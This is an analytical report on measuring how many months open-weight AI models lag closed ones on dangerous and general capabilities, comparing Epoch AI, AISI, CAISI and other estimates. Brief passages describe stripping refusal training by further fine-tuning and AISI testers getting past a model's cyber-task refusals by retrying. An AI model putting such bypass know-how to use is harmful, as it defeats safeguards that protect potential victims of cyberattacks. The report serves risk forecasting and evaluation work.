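# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones on dangerous capabilities, and how to forecast when they catch up

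## What the lag is, and which models and dates it compares

A trained AI language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The weights hold what the model has learned. Developers of open-weight models post the weights on the internet, where anyone can download them, run the model on their own or rented machines, and alter it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and get replies.

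The strongest models so far are closed, and open-weight models match their scores some months later. Estimates of this lag vary considerably. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated an average of three months in October 2025 and four months for the first five months of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack skill, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind. The estimates differ partly because the groups use different tests, and partly because each group chooses, before testing, which models to include and which dates to measure between.

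### What a developer gives up by posting the weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open: models that no outsider can use, chat-only access, API access, API access that lets customers retrain a copy for their own needs, downloadable weights, and weights published with the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. Most models that people call "open source" come without the training data and code, so "open-weight" is the more accurate name. For dangerous capabilities, the distinction that matters is whether the developer has released the weights.

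Until then, the developer can monitor what users ask for, run automatic filters over requests and answers, ban accounts, fix a weakness for every user at once, and take the model down. All of this depends on control over access, which AISI counts as permanently lost once the weights are public. If someone uses an open-weight model on a private machine to write malware, no company can notice and cut them off, as the developer of a closed model could.

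One safeguard does come with the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and that training changes the weights themselves. Someone with the weights can train the model further until the refusals stop, and Bengio and colleagues cite several studies of this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose. AISI's testers did not need to retrain DeepSeek V4 Pro. It occasionally refused a cyber task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

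A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to unlock. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can withstand hostile retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may make the model less useful for legitimate purposes. How well such measures work against determined people outside a laboratory remains an open question, which they call a key gap in the evidence.

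Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can remove a model, which stops many casual users but not anyone who kept a copy or finds one elsewhere. Users can also ignore a developer's fix for a flaw. Licences do little to control how models are used. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it. Anyone estimating the spread of a dangerous skill should therefore count every downloadable model as open-weight, whatever its licence permits.

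Theft of a closed model's weights would cut the lag to almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Published lags count only deliberate releases.

### Frontier, lag, gap and threshold

The frontier for closed or open-weight models is the best score any model of that type has reached by a given date. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in score between the two frontiers on the same date.

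In this example with invented numbers, a test of hacking skill is scored from 0 to 100, and the frontiers move as follows over one year, always on the first of the month.

| Month | Closed frontier | Open-weight frontier | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| May | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| July | 55 | 42 | 13 |
| September | 70 | 42 | 28 |
| November | 70 | 56 | 14 |

A closed model first scores 40 in January, and an open-weight model passes 40 in July, so the lag at that score is six months. The lag at 55 is also six months, from May to November. Meanwhile, the gap in scores varies between 10 and 28 points, and it more than doubles in September although no open-weight model got worse. No open-weight model has reached 70 by November, so the lag at that score is not yet known, except that it will be more than two months.

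*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as D − T, where D is the day an open-weight model came out and T is the earliest day on which any closed model had scored as high or higher. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in the same June 2026 snapshot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind by the D − T definition and nine points behind the best closed model, and a reader given only one of these figures can easily mistake it for the other.

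A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government says extra safeguards are necessary. OpenAI, for example, retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models to bring out harmful skills and reported that they still stayed below its "high" thresholds. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities are usually about thresholds, and the lag can depend on which threshold is chosen. In the invented table, closed models cross a threshold of 50 in May and open-weight models cross it in November, a lag of six months. At a threshold of 42, the dates are May and July, a lag of two months. The lag changes this much because frontiers move in steps. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* handles this by plotting a separate delay for each level of accuracy, which is less misleading than a single average but leaves very few data points for each level.

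### Which closed models count

Claude Mythos Preview is hard to place in this comparison because Anthropic released it only to selected partners. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the announcement date as 7 April 2026. AISI was able to test the model, and names it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as sources of some of the largest jumps in cyber skill since its testing began. Counting restricted-access models raises the closed frontier on 7 April, while counting only models on general sale delays that rise until a comparable one is available.

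The length of that wait depends on which model counts as comparable to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 went on sale through OpenAI's API on 23 April, so treating it as equal on the skill in question moves the start date by only 16 days. Someone who doesn't consider them equal might instead use Claude Fable 5, which was at the top of Epoch AI's mathematics leaderboards by 12 June, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That moves the start date by up to 66 days, though a mathematics leaderboard can't establish whether Fable 5 matches Mythos Preview on a particular hazardous skill.

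When a closed model goes on general sale through a public API, customers get a version of the skill limited by safeguards. The two governments' institutes switched off those safeguards when they tested American closed models in July 2026, to see the most the models could do. Testers and partners may have had the skill itself for some time before the API date.

Companies keep some models internal, and no choice of rule helps much with these because outsiders rarely know the dates. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results to receive a score on its index, and it warns that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its four-month estimate may therefore understate the lag. Its data list one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and without an index score.

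The case for including restricted models is strong when measuring the lag on dangerous capabilities. Once testers have documented a skill in Mythos Preview, competitors know it is attainable, and partners with access can begin using the model for defence. Waiting for general sale would start the measurement later for a reason that has little to do with the hazard. Internal models would belong in the comparison by the same argument if anyone could date them.

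### Which day starts the count, and which day stops it

Even after the list of models is settled, the lag depends on which date is used for each one. Epoch AI's data has two dates for OpenAI's o3, a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025 for the version that customers could use. Any lag measured against o3 is 117 days (3.8 months) longer from the earlier date than from the later one, even though the test results are the same. That difference is about as large as Epoch's average lag.

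The earlier date is useful because it marks when the world learned that the score was possible. But a developer's own results at an announcement may come from a model version or compute budget that outsiders can't check. The date when independent testers first get the model is a fair compromise if someone has recorded it. AISI uses a simpler method, counting from one release date to another. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so the lag by this method is four months.

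The measured lag also depends on whether it ends when people can first use the open-weight model or when they can download it. These dates are close together for most such models, but for Kimi K3 they were eleven days apart, or about a third of a month. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026, and its Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed a countdown to the release of the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the weights went up that day.

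During the eleven days between K3's launch and the posting of its weights on 27 July, K3 was effectively a closed model, because Moonshot could still filter requests, ban users or withdraw it. Moonshot did little filtering, and its safeguards did not prevent K3 from attempting exploit development when the institutes tested it. But it lost all of these controls once the weights were public, so a lag that measures hazard should end on the day the weights were posted. Launch dates are better for measuring how far one company's engineers trail another's.

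The lag should not depend on when evaluators publish. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before K3's weights, and covered the version that Moonshot hosted. Because of the hosting arrangement, the two institutes could run only some of their tests, on which K3 beat GLM-5.2 and fell well short of the best American models. Before the weights appeared, AISI said it planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once it could download the weights. An early assessment like this gives warning of what will soon be downloadable, but it would be a mistake to treat 23 July as the day K3's capabilities became freely available.

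Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones need more hardware than most people own. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and running it takes far more memory than any home computer has. People without such hardware can rent it. The lag measures when a capability becomes available to anyone with the means to run the model.

### Open against closed, or China against the United States

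CAISI's figure of eight months measures a slightly different gap from AISI's four to seven. CAISI's chart compares the most capable publicly released models from the United States with the most capable from the People's Republic of China, whether or not anyone can download them. The distinction hardly matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is Chinese and open-weight, because the model CAISI found it similar to, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, is American and closed. The eight months is therefore also the gap between an open-weight model and a closed one.

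The two comparisons come apart when the best Chinese model is closed or the best open-weight model is not Chinese, and both have happened. On Epoch AI's index Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers can reach only through an API, scored 149.1 when it came out on 31 March 2026. That put it above Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 148.2. A week later Z.ai posted GLM-5.1, with 149.9. A count of Chinese models would have moved on 31 March, and a count of open-weight models had to wait until 7 April. (The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so the order itself is far from certain.)

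In 2023 the difference was larger and in the opposite direction. The American company Meta released the weights of Llama 2-70B, which scores 113.1 on the index, in July. The Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B, which scores 117.4, on 2 November. Counting only Chinese models would therefore have dated that level of ability up to three and a half months later than counting all open-weight models. Since then Chinese developers have become the main source of leading open-weight models, so the two measures now give nearly the same answer. They could diverge again if an American company released the weights of a leading model or the best Chinese laboratories stopped releasing theirs. The US–China lag would then be a poor guide to what people can download.

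CAISI sometimes distinguishes Chinese models from open-weight ones. In its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, it referred to a Chinese "domestic frontier" and separately to a global frontier for open-weight models. It compared GLM-5.2 with other open-weight models and with closed American ones, and judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. The trend lines in the joint K3 assessment, however, are again for American and Chinese models. K3 belongs on that kind of chart at 16 July, the day of its public launch, and on a chart of open-weight models at 27 July.

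Together, these choices can change the measured lag by more than two months. If an open-weight model equals Mythos Preview and its developer posts the weights eleven days after the API launch, as Moonshot did with K3, two analysts who agree on every test score could still report different lags. Counting from 7 April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached its partners, to the posting of the weights gives a lag 77 days longer than counting from Fable 5's release on 12 June to the API launch. That difference is large compared with AISI's estimate of four to seven months. A forecast avoids this error if it counts past lags and the new case by the same rule. AISI's estimate measures the time from one public release to another, so adding it to 7 April would put the expected date about two months too early, if Fable 5 is the right public equivalent.

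## Computing the lag on a general capability index

Measuring a lag requires scoring closed and open-weight models on a shared scale that still separates models after several years of progress. A single benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) rarely provides such a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks stop separating the best models within a few years of appearing, and sometimes within months. Two models also can't be compared directly on a benchmark unless both have been run on it.

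A capability index avoids both problems by estimating one number per model from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch publishes the formula, the scores and the procedure for calculating the lag, so a reader can redo parts of the calculation by hand and see how much small changes affect the result.

### How ECI turns many scores into one

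ECI uses the mathematics of item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, based on who answered which questions correctly. IRT lets educators compare pupils who took different exams. ECI treats AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions.

Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty d and a slope a. The formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is:

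expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

This is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 25% for a model at 140 to 72% for a model at 150. On WeirdML, a machine-learning programming test with a slope of 0.08, it rises from 39% to 59% over the same ten points. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well near its difficulty, but models far above that level all score near 100%, and models far below it all score near zero.

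A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores fit the real ones. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes the other scores from independent leaderboards or from developers, who can cherry-pick the results they report. It rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. When a model has several settings, such as more or less time to think, Epoch keeps the best result on each benchmark. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

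The absolute scores have no meaning on their own. The formula depends only on the difference between C and d, multiplied by a, so adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave its predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch notes that, at the index's launch, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The time horizon, measured by the research nonprofit METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. At that rate of doubling, an eight-point gap is about a threefold difference in task length.

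Epoch AI fits all models jointly, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. GPT-5 in its best setting was 5.8 points above o3 in the October 2025 table, but GPT-5 was only 2.7 points above o3 in the May 2026 table, which combines each model's settings. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, rose from 134.8 to 140.6 between the same two tables. A lag calculation should therefore take every score from a single table.

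The biggest simplification is describing a model with a single number. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully do this, but defend the approach as the simplest version worth trying. The index predicts benchmark results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions explain 81% of the variation in real results on average. It also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. But some models' results differ from the predictions in ways that suggest specialisation. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

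This weakness matters more for dangerous capabilities than for general ones, because a specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very good in its own field. The general index also includes almost no cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, so Epoch calculates a separate index for cyber skills. The general lag is a reasonable starting point for a hazard that nobody has measured directly, but a poor substitute for direct measurements where they exist.

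### Four months or six

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI went through the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May and did the same calculation for each one:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those available by that day.
2. Compare it with each of the models that have held the overall record, all of them closed in this period.
3. Find the most recent date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
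4. Count the days from that date to the day in question.

The lag is the average of the 148 results.

The third step needs a significance test because ECI scores are estimates. Epoch uses the bootstrap, which builds many alternative data sets by drawing at random from the real benchmark scores, with repeats allowed, and refits the index on each. The spread of the results shows how much a model's ECI depends on which benchmark scores are in the data. Epoch compares the two models within each refit, so that a quirk of the data that raises both of them doesn't look like a difference. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up.

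Suppose an open-weight model beats closed model A in 30% of refits, B in 8% and C in 2%, and that the closed models came out in that order, two months apart. By the 5% rule, the open-weight model has caught up with B but not C, so the lag starts on the day C came out. But the open-weight model probably has a lower score than A, since it loses to A in most refits. Someone who compares the scores directly would start the lag when A came out, four months earlier.

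With Epoch's data, the 5% rule gives an average lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model's own score to be higher than the closed model's gives an average of six months for the same models, test results and days. The average capability gap over the period was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), whichever rule is used.

The 5% rule treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the difference is statistically significant, so noisier data can make the lag look shorter. If evaluators ran fewer tests on open-weight models, fewer comparisons would show a significant difference, and the measured lag would tend to fall without any model improving. The uncertainty in May 2026 was large. Epoch AI's interval for o3, for example, ran from 144.2 to 154.3, while a later edition gives 145.3 to 148.5, about a third as wide. Epoch has also replaced the fitting method since its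 first version of the index. Repeating the May calculation with tighter intervals could well give a lag closer to six months, though the intervals for single models don't determine how paired comparisons would come out.

Six months is the better central estimate of how long open-weight models take to reach a given ECI, because it compares one best guess with another. Four months is closer to a lower bound, because it measures the time since the closed frontier was last not clearly ahead. A defender who wants to be ready early has good reason to plan for four months, though it is a cautious figure and not the most likely one.

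### A gap of 1.7 points that changes the lag by three months

Under the stricter rule, a small difference in score can change the lag by months, as two open-weight models from April 2026 show. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, has an ECI of 149.94, just below the 150.00 of GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. The lag for GLM-5.1 is therefore 243 days, or eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.60, which is above GPT-5. The first closed model it falls short of is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025, so the lag for Kimi K2.6 is 153 days, or five months.

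The two models differ by 1.66 points, or about six percentage points on the ARC-AGI curve above. The 0.06-point gap between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5 is about a quarter of a percentage point, far too little for any of these tests to detect. Epoch's intervals for GLM-5.1 (147.6 to 157.1) and GPT-5 (146.4 to 157.6) overlap almost completely. If GLM-5.1 had scored a fraction of a point higher, the date from which its lag is counted could have moved by up to three months.

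Epoch's table marks Kimi K2.6 as open-weight but leaves the same field blank for GLM-5.1, so it doesn't confirm that people could download GLM-5.1 on 7 April. Without GLM-5.1, the best open-weight model that day would have been Kimi K2.5. Its score of 148.22 is also below GPT-5's, so the lag would still have been at least eight months.

The table follows the two frontiers over the last seven weeks of Epoch's period, using the scores themselves and ignoring their uncertainty.

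| Date (2026) | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Capability gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | GLM-5.1, 149.94 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.73 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 19 April | GLM-5.1, 149.94 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.73 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.73 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 23 April | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.35 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| 28 May | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.35 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

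The lag averages 6.3 months over these 52 days, close to Epoch's six months for the whole period, and daily values range from 5.0 to 8.4 months. A new open-weight leader shortens the lag immediately, as on 20 April. A new closed leader, as on 23 April, widens the capability gap but has no immediate effect on the lag, because Kimi K2.6 still falls short of the same closed model from the previous November.

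The same scores show why one model's lag can mislead someone who cares about a fixed threshold. GPT-5 reached a score of 150 on 7 August 2025. GLM-5.1 fell just short of that threshold, and Kimi K2.6 became the first open-weight model in the table to pass it, on 20 April 2026. Open-weight models therefore crossed the threshold 256 days, or 8.4 months, after closed ones. Yet Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind on its release day, because it scored above 150 and its lag is measured from the later closed model that it nearly matched. A model's lag on its release day is never longer than the wait for a threshold it has just crossed.

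### Converting a capability gap into months

Dividing the capability gap in points by the closed frontier's rate of improvement gives a rough check on the lag. This assumes that both frontiers rise at the same steady rate. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. An Epoch AI analysis that dates the acceleration to April 2024 puts the recent rate at about 15 points a year. At these rates, the average gap of 8 points corresponds to a lag of 6.4 to 6.9 months.

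This gives limited support to the six-month figure over the four-month one. Both calculations use the same index, so they share any error in it, such as scores that overstate the ability of open-weight models, which tend to do worse on private tests. The division also ignores uncertainty about which models are significantly better, so it resembles the stricter rule by construction. It does provide a check against accidents of timing, because a single model that scores just above or just below a closed rival can move the lag by months but changes the average gap only slightly.

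Uncertainty in the gap carries over to the lag. A 7-point gap at 15 points a year gives a lag of 5.6 months, while an 11-point gap at 14 points a year gives 9.4 months. The rate also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, implying a rate of less than 12 points a year. But Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, scored 166 in figures Epoch published that October, 16 points above GPT-5 in just under 13 months, or about 15 points a year. It is therefore safer to fit the rate to many models than to take it from any two.

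On a single day, the conversion can be off by more than a month. The 7.8-point gap on 7 April converts to 6.7 months at 14 points a year, but the lag in the table is 8.0 months. The 6.1-point gap on 20 April converts to 5.3 months, against a lag of 5.0. The frontiers rise in steps and the formula assumes straight lines, so it works best on averages over several months. It also needs a recent rate of progress. At Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, which is only 6 points a year, an 8-point gap would convert to 16 months.

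Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, measured the lag differently, by fitting trends to METR's time horizons. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Mozilla found a lag of about 4.4 months, near Epoch's lower figure. Fitting trends has the advantage of smoothing out the steps. But the agreement with Epoch is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's time horizons are one of the benchmarks in ECI and because Mozilla promotes open models. Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

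Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the same index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This average is much longer than the open-weight one, but it includes closed Chinese models and covers a longer period, so it shouldn't replace the open-weight estimate. The range shows how far a single lag can be from the average.

### Matching release dates on the Artificial Analysis indices

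yaroslavvb measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with the D − T, or match-date, method. It counts back from each open-weight model to the first closed model with an equal or higher score, so it needs no resampling. The analysis includes only the 23 of 324 open-weight models that beat every earlier one. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest lag, 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. CAISI, using tests it chose itself, put the same model about eight months behind.

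The match-date method treats every score as exact, so a fraction of a point can change the match, as it can under Epoch's stricter rule. If an open-weight model exactly ties a closed one, the match-date method counts the lag from the day the closed model came out. Epoch's rule counts from the day a better closed model replaced it, which gives a shorter lag.

The version of the index matters too, because Artificial Analysis rebuilds its Intelligence Index as tests become too easy. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June 2026. After the company switched to version 4.3 in September, Tom's Hardware reported a score of 53 for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The score fell because the tests changed, so an analyst who mixed the two versions would wrongly conclude that the best closed models had become less capable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version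 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations.

To avoid this, yaroslavvb used version 4.1 for every model, including those from 2023. But version 4.1 consists of hard, recent tests on which old models all score close to zero, so their order is mostly noise. Version 4.1 ranked Solar Mini, a small model, above stronger open-weight models of its time, and yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand. Results for recent models are more reliable.

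Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which, like ECI, uses item response theory to put models from different years on one scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the match-date method to this index, using the day a model's weights became public as its release date. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, or 84 if dated by its API launch.

A lag needs a date attached because it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then drops. When Moonshot posted the weights of its next leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026, the model scored about as high as Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Raschka put its lag at 93 days because another 29 days had passed.

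A lag of 64 days and a lag of 93 days are therefore both correct for the same model. The lag is shortest at release, so Epoch's average over all days is longer than an average over release days would be. If a new open-weight leader arrives every four months, each three months behind on arrival, the lag grows from three months to seven before the next arrives and averages five months over all days. This explains some of the difference between the match-date results and Epoch's six months, though probably not all. Kimi K2.6 was already five months behind by ECI on its release day, and the May 2026 table gives no ECI score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the two indices partly cover different models.

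Steps in the closed frontier affect lags on this index as much as they do on ECI. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 323, 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because Ergo's nearest match was Claude Fable 5 and Kimi's was Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released 84 days later. A forecaster who used Ergo's lag for open-weight models as a whole would overstate the lag by almost three months, because anyone could already download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

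## Why held-out tests show a longer lag

In May 2026, published estimates of the lag differed by a factor of four. Epoch AI's average was four months, or six under its stricter rule, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI also said DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only about two months, because V4 Pro's scores were roughly level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

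DeepSeek itself estimated in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. In its internal evaluation of agent work (multi-step tasks in which a model uses tools), V4 Pro scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. The benchmark scores that CAISI summarised as parity are also uneven. V4 Pro beat GPT-5.4 at competitive programming, but it solved only 38% of the problems in Apex, a set of hard competition mathematics, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 61%.

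Epoch's and CAISI's estimates are also closer than they look. CAISI compared best estimates, so its eight-month lag should be set against Epoch's six-month one, which leaves about two months to explain. The most obvious possible explanation is the choice of tests, because CAISI's suite included held-out benchmarks, whose questions are kept private so that developers cannot train on or tune to them.

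### How CAISI combined its tests

Like Epoch, CAISI used item response theory, but in a simpler form. It treated every task inside a benchmark as a separate exam question and gave each one a single number, its difficulty δ, with no slope. A model of ability θ solves the task with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

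CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Opus 4.6 therefore has about three times V4 Pro's odds, and GPT-5.5, which is 460 points ahead, has about 12 times. (The tripling is rounded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives the scale as a tenfold increase per 400 points, which makes GPT-5.5's odds 14 times V4 Pro's.) On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, and on one that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, about 60%.

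CAISI weighted five subject areas equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also weighted the benchmarks within each area equally. Three of the nine tests it ran on V4 Pro covered mathematics and only one, ARC-AGI-2, covered abstract reasoning, so ARC-AGI-2 counted three times as much as each mathematics test.

The statistical method gives hard tests still more weight. In this kind of statistical model, a task's influence on the ability estimate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the AI's chance of solving the task. That is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and 0.04 for one it solves 96% of the time. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests, so they had little effect on its final score. The ±28-point margin of error on that score covers uncertainty in the fit but not the choice of tests.

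### Where V4 Pro fell behind

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
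| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

On the first six tests, V4 Pro is at most seven points behind GPT-5.5 and, on average, level with Opus 4.6. On the last three it is 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 and 14 to 17 behind Opus 4.6. "Semi-private" means that the ARC Prize Foundation, which owns ARC-AGI-2, doesn't publish the tasks but may have exposed them to a few outside companies.

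Some of this contrast is a ceiling effect, since models that all score above 90% have little room to differ. Comparing odds is a rough way to correct for that. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 2.7 times V4 Pro's on GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 times on FrontierScience. On the last three tests the ratio is between 4.4 and 5.2, so the ceiling does not account for most of the difference. (All of these are below 12 because a benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that both nearly always fail.)

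DeepSeek's report covers only two of the nine tests in the table, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. It omits FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests, and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all four, so the table doesn't quite support the conclusion that DeepSeek chose its tests to flatter its model. The secrecy of some tests doesn't fully explain the longer lag either, because CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, is public. V4 Pro did worst on two tests that require long sequences of computer commands and one made of unfamiliar puzzles. The tests where it keeps up mostly ask for a short answer to a hard question.

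The two software tests allow the cleanest comparison in the table because they cover the same subject. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix reported bugs in well-known public code. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and the result is scored on hidden test cases. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by five points on the public test and by 16 on the private one.

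The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, from another developer, Z.ai, which described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75% on SWE-bench Verified, six points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, it scored 42% against GPT-5.5's 78%, and was well below Opus 4.6. But rewriting a whole tool, as in PortBench, is a longer job than fixing one bug, as in SWE-bench Verified, so even these two tests differ in more than whether their problems are public.

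### Public and private tests across 17 benchmarks

In 2026, the people who run WeirdML, a machine-learning programming test, made a broader comparison using nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, with results mostly from Epoch AI's database. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. By this measure, public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

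Their method measures the time between a closed model first reaching a new score on a benchmark, usually at steps of five percentage points, and an open-weight model reaching the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these marks when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 passed the same marks on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months on each. If the same two models produce several lags on one benchmark, the pair counts only once. This left about 110 measurements, each dated to the release of the open-weight model. The wait for a fixed score tends to be longer than a model's lag on its release day, so the eight to ten months shouldn't be compared directly with Epoch's six. The ratio between public and private tests is safer to use, because the same method produced both numbers.

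The data have several weaknesses, which the WeirdML team discusses at length:

- On six of the nine public tests, some or all of the scores come from developers or from submissions by others, with varying settings. Only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, have scores from a single independent tester using comparable settings throughout.
- Some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI tasks when testers sent them through an API. Both would help closed models and make the lag look too long.
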